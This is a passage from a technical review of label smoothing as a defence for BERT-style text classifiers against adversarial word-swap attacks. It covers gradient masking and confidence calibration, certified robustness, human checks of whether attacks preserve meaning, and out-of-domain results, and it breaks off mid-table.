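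| Adversarial smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| TTSO | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

PGD is slower than label smoothing because it computes a separate gradient for each of its five steps before updating the model on a batch, while smoothing changes only the target. Liu and colleagues found that one pass through SST-2 took BERT 260 seconds with ordinary training, 272 with Flooding and 1,305 with PGD.

These ratios leave out the search for settings. Trying five values of α with each of three learning rates takes 15 training runs, each using 1.1 times the compute of an ordinary run, for a total equivalent to 16.5 ordinary runs. With PGD at default settings, only the three learning rates need to be tried, which takes the compute of about 19 ordinary runs on SST-2. FreeLB needs the equivalent of fewer than 8. Smoothing keeps its full compute advantage only if the user fixes α in advance.

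### Decoder models used as classifiers

All the regularisers in these comparisons were tested on encoders, which read a whole text at once. Decoders, the models behind chatbots, generate text one word at a time but can also classify it. Wang and Lin left them out of the attacks, partly because the ones they prompted were less accurate on clean text. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.46% on SST-2 and 76.90% on MRPC without examples in the prompt, while the much smaller BERT scored 91.54% and 84.40% after fine-tuning. Llama 3 was prompted rather than fine-tuned, so these scores are weak evidence of how a fine-tuned decoder would perform.

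Wang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a decoder model, Qwen2.5. TextFooler reduced its accuracy on SST-2 from 93.47% to 5.66%, slightly below BERT's 6.32% under the same attack. Their defence, which removes the strongest shared direction from the word representations of each text, added 24 points to BERT's accuracy under TextFooler but only 3 to Qwen2.5's. Label smoothing can be applied to a fine-tuned decoder without changing the loss, because the decoder also has one logit per class, but a gain measured on BERT may not carry over.

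## Re-tests that correct for the model's confidence

A classifier can score well under attack because few word swaps would fool it, or because the attack fails to find the many that would. When the model causes the search to fail in this way, the effect is called gradient masking. The term comes from image recognition, where most attacks follow gradients. TextFooler uses no gradients, but it guides its search by how much the probability falls when it deletes a word, and a model can mask that signal too.

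Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence is enough to hide it, and they call the resulting false gain an illusion of robustness.

### Changing only the test-time temperature

Raina and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the film-review dataset that other papers call MR. They made two copies of the trained model and divided the logits by a different constant for each. One copy had an average confidence of 99.98% and the other 50.00007%. Both copies predict the same class as the original on every text, so the same word swaps change the prediction of all three.

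TextFooler reduced the original model's accuracy to 17.82% and the overconfident copy's to 54.35%. Four forms of adversarial training scored between 15% and 22% on the same dataset. Making the model overconfident therefore appeared more than twice as effective as any of them, although it gives no protection.

The effect was similar with other models. Overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa and from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT.

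### Two ways to undo the change

An attacker can correct the model's confidence by applying temperature scaling to a copy of the model, using labelled held-out texts, and then attack that copy. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, but Raina and colleagues still checked each adversarial text on the unmodified model.

The other correction is to search directly for the temperature at which the attack works best. Accuracy under attack is lowest at moderate temperatures and rises towards both extremes, so a standard one-dimensional search can find the minimum. The search first compares T = 1 with T = 10 to choose a direction, then narrows the range in at most ten iterations. Each trial runs DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, on the held-out texts. The temperature found by this search also works for the other attacks.

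The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. Clean accuracy is 88.96% in every row.

| Model | Correction | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident | None | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident | Calibration | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Overconfident | Direct search | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.90 | 21.06 |
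| Underconfident | None | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Underconfident | Calibration | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident | Direct search | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

Both corrections remove nearly all of the overconfident copy's advantage. Calibration does not help with the underconfident copy, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is hard to find because it must lie between 0 and 1.

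A more specific explanation is that the gradient is too small. At 50.00007% confidence, the logit gap is about three millionths, and the gradient with respect to the temperature is about one millionth. With their learning rate of 0.01, 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent would move the temperature by less than 0.0001, but it has to fall from 1 to about a millionth. Trying temperatures at powers of ten would avoid this problem.

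Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a calibration method with more adjustable parameters. It was unstable and made the underconfident copy look far more robust, with an average accuracy of 70.33% under TextFooler.

Calibration takes little compute, and an attacker using a commercial service would need to submit only ordinary texts, whereas the direct search sends many near-identical queries that the service might detect and block. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as the minimum for every robustness evaluation.

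### Illusions that arise by accident

This effect can arise without anyone tampering with the model. Raina and colleagues first noticed it in DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition that they adapted to text. DDi-AT scored 56.54% under TextFooler before calibration and 18.36% after. They traced the overconfidence to gradient rescaling. PGD adversarial training with the same rescaling scored 58.02% before calibration and 17.73% after.

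Without gradient rescaling, calibration changed TextFooler's results by at most 0.03 points, both for the undefended model and for four kinds of adversarial training. These models averaged about 97% confidence, so ordinary overconfidence does not distort the attack's results.

Calibration can also reverse the ranking of two versions of a model. DDi-AT uses a short gradient attack during training. With three steps in that attack, calibration lowered accuracy under PWWS from 61.07% to 23.08%, while with seven steps it lowered accuracy from 40.06% to 31.21%.

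### Why the search fails

Raina and colleagues examined how overconfidence affects two attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, by comparing how each attack ranks the words of a text for the original model and for the overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

With two classes, exact arithmetic would have given TextFooler the same ranking both times. At any temperature, the deletion that narrows the gap most also lowers the true-class probability most. TextFooler adds a bonus when a deletion flips the prediction, but those deletions already have the highest scores, so the bonus does not change the order. The same reasoning applies when the attack chooses between candidate replacements. (PWWS combines two scores in a way that depends on their scale, so its final order of substitutions can change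 even without rounding.)

Rounding therefore probably scrambles TextFooler's ranking, because many words tie with a score of zero once the gap exceeds about 17. Near 50%, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so the underconfident copy's average confidence is only about a dozen steps above 50%. This leaves TextFooler a coarse signal, which is consistent with the smaller rise in accuracy, from 17.82% to 20.98%.

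An attack would also depend on the temperature if it used a rule with a fixed threshold, such as skipping any word that lowers the probability by less than 0.01.

The attacker can sometimes recover the signal without calibrating. At a logit gap of 30, the true class's probability rounds to 1, but the other class's probability is about 10⁻¹³, which a 32-bit number can still represent. If the service reports that probability in full, the attacker can recover the gap from its logarithm.

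### What the correction implies for label smoothing

Raina and colleagues did not test a label-smoothed model, but the same arithmetic applies. A two-class model that fits its targets at α = 0.45 has a logit gap of 1.24 and a confidence of 77.5%, far from both regions where rounding matters. If its accuracy is 92%, calibration would divide its logits by about 0.5, which doubles the gap. The ranking of words and candidates would not change, so TextFooler would make the same swaps.

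The black-box gains that Yang and colleagues measured on SST-2 and Yelp are therefore unlikely to be artefacts that calibration would remove. If rounding had protected the ordinary models, the comparison would understate the benefit of smoothing, but TextFooler fooled those models on more than 96% of the texts they had classified correctly.

With three or more classes, the temperature can change the order of the candidate swaps even without rounding. Suppose an attacker of a four-class news model can choose between two swaps. After swap A, the true class's logit is 1 above the closest rival's and 5 above those of the other two classes. After swap B, it is 1.5 above all three.

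| Temperature | True-class probability after A | After B | TextFooler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4% | 59.9% | B |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 99.3% | A |

Swap A brings the text closer to a wrong label because it leaves the closest wrong class only 1 logit behind the correct one. At a low temperature, the calculation depends mostly on the closest wrong class, so the search tends to choose swap A. At a high temperature, all the wrong classes count almost equally, so the search may reduce the average gap without bringing any wrong class close to the correct one.

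This could help explain why underconfidence had such a large effect on AG News, which has four classes. It raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%. But on Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, accuracy rose only from 5.77% to 6.78%, so the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation.

Smoothing at α = 0.45 is much milder than the underconfidence in these tests. With four classes, it gives a target confidence of 66%, compared with barely more than 25% for an extremely underconfident model. Still, Yang and colleagues found their largest black-box gains on AG News, and a change in search order could account for some of them. An attack that ranks candidates by the logit gap between the true class and its closest rival would show whether it does, because no temperature can change that ranking.

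### What survives from a high training temperature

Raina and colleagues also applied the correction to their proposed defence, which is training at a high temperature. The next table shows DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes. All the models in the table used gradient rescaling.

| Attack | T = 1, calibrated | T = 200, uncorrected | T = 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.40 | 38.87 | 35.83 |
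| TextFooler | 18.79 | 56.62 | 26.83 |
| PWWS | 21.36 | 61.01 | 31.49 |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11 | 67.20 | 35.18 |

Under TextFooler, correcting for the model's confidence shrinks an apparent gain of 38 points to 8. The remaining gain is still larger than that from PGD adversarial training without gradient rescaling, which reached 19.92%. Longer training does not explain it, since the model trained at T = 1 was still at 18.76% after twice as many passes. However, the average of 26.83% comes from three training runs with a standard deviation of 4.57, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

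High temperature also helped when Raina and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. With PGD, calibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.73% to 24.55%. They report similar improvements for three other methods, but under every attack the T = 1 figures for those methods are the same, to two decimal places, as the earlier results without gradient rescaling. Separately trained models would be unlikely to produce such close matches, so the comparisons may not isolate the effect of temperature.

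On other datasets, the benefit is smaller or depends on the exact setting. These are calibrated accuracies under TextFooler:

| Dataset | Task | T = 1 | Higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 5.43 | 9.17 at T = 10 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 20.71 | 18.92 at T = 10, 23.46 at T = 50 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 38.83 | 43.92 at T = 10, 31.88 at T = 50 |
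| AG News | News topic | 29.46 | 23.50 at T = 20 |
| AG News, 10,000 training texts | News topic | 32.33 | 38.33 at T = 20 |

Choosing the best temperature after seeing the results would also slightly overstate the gains. On AG News, a high temperature made the model less robust when it was trained on the full training set, but more robust when it was trained on about a tenth of it. Raina and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

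Wang and Lin reported much larger gains on the same film reviews in their 2025 benchmark. They trained at T = 10, not 200, so the fairest comparison is with the T = 10 results of Raina and colleagues. The table again gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Raina and colleagues, T = 1 | T = 10, calibrated | Wang and Lin, no defence | T = 10, no correction described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01 | 25.88 | 3.94 | 35.27 |
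| RoBERTa | 17.01 | 21.96 | 6.75 | 42.40 |
| DeBERTa | 18.79 | 23.23 | 9.94 | 47.84 |

Wang and Lin's gains are 31 to 38 points, while the calibrated gains are 4 to 5. Confidence is the most likely reason for most of this difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the studies trained their models differently and even their undefended models differ by 9 to 17 points.

Correcting the benchmark could also change how the defences rank. Label smoothing added 8 to 14 points on this dataset, and calibration should barely change a two-class result under TextFooler. If the gains from training at T = 10 shrank to about 5 points, label smoothing would rank higher.

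### Masking that a temperature cannot correct

Calibration addresses only the scale of the logits. A model can also misdirect the attack's search, and label smoothing causes this in image classifiers. Fu and colleagues trained a ten-class classifier of small photographs with label smoothing at α = 0.9, the value that worked best against a 20-step PGD attack. They compared it with a model trained on adversarial images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

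| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| PGD, 10 larger steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps, loss based on the logit gap | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| Separate attempts aimed at different wrong classes | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| 100 steps with automatic step size | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.13 |
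| PGD images made for an ordinary model | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Under PGD, the smoothed model looks much more robust than the adversarially trained one. Better searches reduce the smoothed model's accuracy almost to zero but barely change the adversarially trained model's. The smoothed model also did better against 20 small steps than against 10 larger ones, another sign that its apparent robustness is misleading. Fu and colleagues conclude that smoothing causes gradient attacks to get stuck, which larger steps or a new starting point can prevent.

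Changing the temperature would not have exposed this problem, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and dividing the logits by a constant does not change the sign of the logit gap's gradient. PGD on the logit gap still left the smoothed model with 74.10% accuracy.

Negative label smoothing gives a similar reason for caution. It uses a smoothing factor below zero, which gives the true class a target above 1 and the others targets below 0, so training pushes the logits further apart. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) applied it to face recognition at α = −0.05. The success rate of PGD fell from 100% to 13.94% when any wrong answer counted as a success. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer, it succeeded 98.52% of the time against the same model.

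An image that produces a chosen wrong answer also produces a wrong answer, so the untargeted attack should have succeeded at least as often as the targeted one. Struppek and colleagues present its lower success rate as greater robustness, but the rate is much better evidence that the attack's search failed. Saturation would explain the difference, because when the true class has a probability near 1, the gradient for lowering it almost vanishes, while the gradient for raising a chosen wrong class remains large.

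These results do not establish that smoothing misleads word-swap attacks, because Fu and colleagues used twice the smoothing factor of the main experiments on text, and their attacks took small steps through a continuous space. But TextFooler never undoes a swap, so it can also fail when a different sequence of swaps would have succeeded.

A transfer test, which uses adversarial texts made for an ordinary model, can reveal such failures because it does not search the defended model at all. Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi-AT:

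| Attack on DDi-AT | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, uncorrected | 39.18 | 56.54 | 61.07 | 66.73 |
| Transferred from an ordinary model | 48.91 | 52.47 | 50.00 | 48.53 |
| Direct, calibrated | 31.80 | 18.36 | 23.08 | 22.89 |

For three of the four attacks, the transferred texts did more damage than the uncorrected direct attack, which is a sign of masking. But they did far less damage than the calibrated attack. TextFooler's texts usually lie just past the ordinary model's decision boundary, so a second model with a slightly different boundary may still classify them correctly.

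Passing a transfer test is weak evidence of robustness. The model trained at T = 200 kept 46.90% accuracy against transferred TextFooler texts, and Raina and colleagues take this as evidence that it is robust. DDi-AT kept 52.47% in the same kind of test, but calibration removed nearly all of its advantage. The test also needs a control, such as a second ordinary model from a separate training run, to show how many of the texts would transfer without any defence.

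### Certificates that need no search

Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no allowed combination of word swaps changes the prediction. The allowed swaps come from a fixed list of substitutes for each word. With eight substitutes per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion, so the proof must cover them all without testing each one.

Interval bound propagation does this by drawing a box around the vectors of a word and all its substitutes. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that any point in the boxes could produce. If the lowest logit of the true class is above the highest logit of every other class, the prediction is safe. The bounds widen at each layer, so the method often fails to certify texts that are safe.

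Randomised smoothing, which is unrelated to label smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text, predicts the most common label, and derives a robustness guarantee from the label counts. The guarantee applies to this combined prediction, not to the original classifier used alone.

More recent methods limit how fast the output can change. Growth Bound Matrices, introduced in 2025, bound the slope of each output with respect to each input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on curvature. If a set of swaps moves the input by δ, output i can change by at most

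Σ M_ij · |δ_j| + ½ Σ K_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|

where M holds the largest possible slopes and K the largest possible curvatures. A prediction is certified when these limits leave no room for another class to overtake the true one.

The curvature term cannot tighten this bound. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second only loosens it. Curvature would help if the calculation used the actual slope at the original text instead of the largest slope anywhere. Penalising curvature during training could still make a model more robust, but this bound does not show that it does.

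In their results table, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy on Yahoo question topics under an attack that searches over combinations of substitutes, though they describe this result as certified accuracy. They attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly. Since its clean accuracy was 63.3%, the model classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack.

A real certificate would suit a label-smoothed model because it compares the logit gap with the largest possible change in that gap, so rescaling the logits cannot alter the result. However, Bouri and colleagues do not include label smoothing among the defences they compare, and they derive bounds only for LSTMs and convolutional networks. Applying their method to a label-smoothed BERT would require new bounds for its architecture.

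### A test procedure for a smoothed classifier

Until certificates are practical for such models, a sound test has to combine several attacks:

1. Train at least five ordinary and five smoothed models with the same settings and different random seeds. Choose α on held-out data, and report clean accuracy for every model.
2. Calibrate all the models on held-out texts. Check that average confidence is now close to accuracy, since the fitting can fail without warning.
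3. Attack each model at the calibrated temperature and at several values above and below it. Test every adversarial text on the unmodified model.
4. Repeat the attack with candidates ranked by the logit gap between the true class and its closest rival. This matters most with three or more classes.
5. Give the search more chances to escape dead ends by varying the order of the words and keeping several partly altered texts at once. For white-box attacks, also retune the balance between fooling the model and preserving the text.
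6. Submit adversarial texts made for one ordinary model to the smoothed models and to the other ordinary models.
7. Count a text as robust only if it survives every attack, and compare the difference between smoothed and ordinary models with the variation between training runs.

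## Human and automatic checks on the adversarial texts

An attack is a fair test only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. If a word substitution turns criticism into praise, a classifier is right to change its prediction, but the attack success rate counts the change as an error. Human evaluations differ on how often attacks change the meaning. Jin and colleagues' judges found TextFooler's texts close in meaning to the originals. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

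### Ratings of whole sentences and of single swaps

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. Similarity to the original was scored as 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" and 0 for "dissimilar", and averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Grammar ratings fell by only about 0.2 on a five-point scale.

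Hauser and colleagues instead asked crowd workers to judge individual word swaps. They ran four attacks on BERT, using AG News and Yelp. For each attack, they showed workers 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside a short fragment with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 5 is "somewhat agree".

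| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Swaps rated above 5, in context | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

Hauser and colleagues calculated the last column, because nobody rated whole texts. They call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If 24% of swaps are valid, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has 5.8% and one with three has 1.4%. They averaged these chances over the number of swaps each attack made.

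This estimate treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it is, if anything, too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But if the valid swaps cluster in the same texts, the estimate is too low, and more than 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what readers are asked. Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when the one changed word reverses the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) made this objection to earlier studies and instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that means "agree". In one of them, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and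 surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Workers can misjudge whether a substitution preserves meaning even when asked directly. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers then added a warning and an example to the instructions.

The studies also apply different standards. Swapping a word can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction", which is odd English but still sounds more like praise than criticism.

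In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about both the meaning and the labels of texts of up to 50 words. Nine attacks had altered these texts to fool DistilBERT on sentiment tasks. The table covers four of the attacks.

| Text | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
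| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Readers doubted that TextFooler had kept the meaning, but they labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals. The high label agreement in Jin and colleagues' study is therefore compatible with the low ratings in Hauser and colleagues' study. Readers labelled BAE's texts much less accurately, at close to the 50% that guessing would give with two classes, so they could infer little about the original label from these texts. If readers otherwise make errors at the usual rate, either BAE reversed the sentiment of about 43% of its texts or it left about 86% so unclear that readers guessed.

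These results cover only sentiment. Jin and colleagues point out that if the first sentence of a pair is about a kid running, changing "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence means the second no longer follows from the first. A model is then correct to change its answer.

Readers can also notice that something is wrong with a text and still recognise its original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the untouched ones. By contrast, *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that readers found synonym swaps in academic papers hard to detect even after a warning. Detection matters if an attacker must also get past human readers, but it does not settle whether the label still holds.

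### Similarity scores are a poor substitute for readers

Attacks rely on automatic filters to preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News articles. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the article. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

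They also tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE use to reject substitutions that change the meaning. Sentences with antonyms swapped in scored about as close to the original as sentences with true synonyms. Even when up to ten words were replaced with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Other encoders gave similar results.

A 2024 competition on attacking misinformation detectors shows how far scores and readers can diverge. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, had annotators check 100 successful attacks from each of six teams on a fact-checking task. These are the results for three teams:

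| Team | Main method | Automatic similarity | Kept the meaning, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Character and word replacement | 0.78 | 96% |
| OpenFact | Word replacement | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word replacement and removal | 0.84 | 7% |

The texts that scored highest of the three on automatic similarity preserved the meaning least often. Fact-checking is an unusually strict test, because changing a date or a name makes a different claim. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) gives an example in which "a professional athlete" became "a professional maid". The annotators agreed with one another only moderately. The problem also occurs outside fact-checking. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), AdvGLUE's creators found that, for most attacks on this widely used robustness benchmark, around 90% of the texts either changed the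 meaning or divided the annotators.

### What happens when the attacks follow stricter rules

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers agreed, on average, that its changes preserved the meaning. The final constraints were a word similarity of at least 0.90, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and a grammar check. The attack's success rate against BERT then fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. A genetic search, which explores many more combinations of swaps, reached only 12.0% on MR under the same constraints, so TextFooler's greedy search was not the main reason its success rate was so low.

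The stricter attack still finds real weaknesses. For example, it made BERT label a negative review as positive by changing "skip the film" to "skip the films". Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds also discard many swaps that readers accept. Chiang and Lee add that many of the remaining swaps are ungrammatical verb forms. In their test, the grammar checker reported about one error for every four or five verbs they deliberately put in the wrong form.

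Hauser and colleagues found a simpler flaw in TextFooler. After each swap, it compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up until the text is far from the original. Comparing every version with the original cut the attack's success rate from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Yang and colleagues ran TextFooler from the same library with default settings, so their success rates probably include texts that drifted this way.

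The replacements also tend to be rare words. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training set, and the median replacement occurred 18 times. Hauser and colleagues therefore trained BERT on similar swaps. In each batch, they used gradients to find the most important 40% of words, replaced them with random neighbours in the word-vector space, and added the altered copies to the batch. TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.37% on AG News and 29.79% on Yelp.

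A second step, applied to the finished classifier, makes eight copies of each incoming text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each copy (leaving out common function words), and adds up the copies' logits. Together, the two steps cut TextFooler's success to 3.93% on AG News and 4.37% on Yelp, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. PWWS and BERT-ATTACK also ended below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted them to more similar replacement words. That restriction alone cut PWWS's success from 64.95% to 16.38% on AG News.

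TextFooler searched for texts that fooled the model without the second step, and the researchers applied that step only afterwards. The rates below 5% therefore do not measure robustness against an attacker who can query the whole system, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The training step alone is a fairer comparison with label smoothing. On AG News, it lowered TextFooler's success by 33 points, compared with 11 for smoothing in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. However, the two teams trained their models differently, and the training step took about 17 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

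### The texts that fooled smoothed models

Yang and colleagues checked their adversarial texts only with automatic scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under a language model, here GPT-2, so a higher value means less fluent text. Similarity compares sentence vectors for the original and altered texts, and the grammar score counts the errors the attack added. The table gives averages over successful attacks on BERT, using SST-2.

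| Attack | Score | Ordinary model | Smoothed, α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Perplexity | 400.31 | 447.58 |
| TextFooler | Similarity | 0.800 | 0.779 |
| TextFooler | Added grammar errors | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| BAE | Perplexity | 300.74 | 305.28 |
| BAE | Similarity | 0.867 | 0.855 |
| BAE | Added grammar errors | −0.05 | −0.04 |

All six differences suggest that the attacker had to accept slightly worse text to fool the smoothed model, but they are small. Under TextFooler, perplexity rose by 12%, similarity fell by 0.021, and grammar errors rose by one per 20 texts. Under BAE, perplexity rose by less than 2%. Yang and colleagues give no measure of spread, and a few very awkward sentences can raise average perplexity considerably. The averages also cover different sets of texts, because TextFooler fooled the ordinary model on about 60 more sentences.

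Yang and colleagues write that the scores suggest the texts made for ordinary models are easier to perceive. This seems reversed, since the texts made for smoothed models are less fluent and should be easier for readers to notice. A change of 0.02 in similarity also cannot establish whether the meaning survived more or less often, because such scores do little to distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

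In one of the paper's two examples, BAE fooled the ordinary BERT by changing the SST-2 review "at once half-baked and overheated" to "at once warm and overheated", but found no successful edit against the smoothed model. The edit replaces a criticism with a word that is usually a compliment for a film. "Overheated" still sounds negative, so the correct label for the new sentence is unclear. The ordinary model may have responded reasonably to a real change in meaning, and the smoothed model may appear robust because it is insensitive to that change. The other example, which changes "no surprises" to "no surprise", is a much fairer test.

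BAE's results on AG News need particular caution because they used a similarity threshold of 0.7 instead of the default 0.93. In Chiang and Lee's experiment on the same dataset, even substituting random common words usually kept similarity above 0.7, so the relaxed filter probably rejected very little. Against an ordinary BERT on AG News, Hauser and colleagues measured a BAE success rate of 14.27% with the default threshold, while Yang and colleagues measured 74.83% with the lower one. Most of the attacks behind the 12-point gain from smoothing would therefore probably have failed under the default threshold.

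### What a fall in attack success means

Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 4% of TextFooler's successes on AG News are valid. If so, valid attacks account for about 3.5 points of its 88.26% success rate against the ordinary model. Smoothing lowered that rate by 10.8 points, so at least 7.3 of those points, and possibly all of them, would come from texts whose meaning the attack had changed.

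The result is more favourable if an attack only has to preserve the label. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews are valid, and much of the fall in attack success on SST-2 and Yelp is probably a real gain in robustness. This may not hold for SNLI, or for BAE, whose texts often leave readers unsure of the sentiment.

Comparing two models under the same attack does not remove the problem, because smoothing may affect valid and invalid attacks differently. A model that is less sensitive to every word will resist both, but it will also miss some real changes in meaning. To separate the effects on valid and invalid attacks, readers could label the adversarial texts from both models without knowing which model each text fooled. The success rate would then count only the texts that keep their original label.

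A stricter attack would need fewer readers but more test texts. If it succeeds only 10% of the time against an ordinary model, a fall to 8% against a defended model on 1,000 texts could easily be due to chance. The Yelp and AG News test sets are large enough for this experiment, but those of SST-2 and MR are not.

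## Attack experiments on out-of-domain text

Classifiers often have to label text unlike their training data, so a defence is more useful if it also works in new domains. Most of the evidence on whether label smoothing does so comes from Yang and colleagues, who found smaller gains on out-of-domain text than in their in-domain tests. Against black-box attacks, the out-of-domain gain ranged from zero to about five percentage points.

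### Results for three pairs of datasets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on one dataset, then attacked them on test texts from another dataset with the same labels, without further training. They ran TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack on all three pairs of datasets. They also ran the gradient-based attack by Guo and colleagues on BERT, but only when it was trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp.

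The table gives percentages, first without smoothing and then with standard smoothing at α = 0.45. The attack rows give the attack success rate.

| Training data | Test data | Measure | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | SST-2 | Clean accuracy | 90.71 → 91.06 | 88.19 → 88.99 |
| MR | SST-2 | TextFooler | 90.90 → 90.93 | 94.28 → 94.59 |
| MR | SST-2 | BAE | 62.83 → 63.10 | 65.41 → 65.72 |
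| MR | SST-2 | SemAttack | 82.68 → 76.07 | 88.56 → 86.21 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Clean accuracy | 92.5 → 92.4 | 91.7 → 91.1 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | TextFooler | 99.57 → 98.27 | 99.78 → 98.02 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | BAE | 63.68 → 60.71 | 68.70 → 63.45 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | SemAttack | 95.80 → 68.17 | 99.02 → 82.15 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Gradient-based | 99.89 → 94.84 | – |
| SNLI | MNLI | Clean accuracy | 73.4 → 72.1 | 65.4 → 62.1 |
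| SNLI | MNLI | TextFooler | 94.82 → 92.79 | 94.50 → 92.59 |
| SNLI | MNLI | BAE | 82.56 → 80.72 | 77.68 → 75.52 |
| SNLI | MNLI | SemAttack | 99.73 → 98.75 | 99.39 → 96.78 |

Smoothing lowered the attack success rate in 15 of the 19 comparisons. The four exceptions are the black-box attacks on models trained on MR, where the rate rose by 0.3 points or less.

Out of domain, label smoothing gives very little protection against an attacker who can choose the strongest method. For BERT, it lowered the highest success rate of any attack by 1.6 points on Yelp and 1.0 on MNLI, and left it unchanged on SST-2. The corresponding in-domain reductions were 9 points on SST-2 and 7 on Yelp.

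### Why the gain on Yelp is smaller

Smoothing protected BERT much less on Yelp reviews when the model was trained on SST-2 instead of Yelp. The change of domain may not explain the whole difference, because Yelp also has about eight times as many training texts as SST-2, and they are much longer. Comparing the SST-2 model's results on Yelp with its results on SST-2 isolates the change of domain more fairly. The table gives the fall in attack success, in percentage points, for all three cases.

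| Attack on BERT | Trained on Yelp, tested on Yelp | Trained on SST-2, tested on Yelp | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
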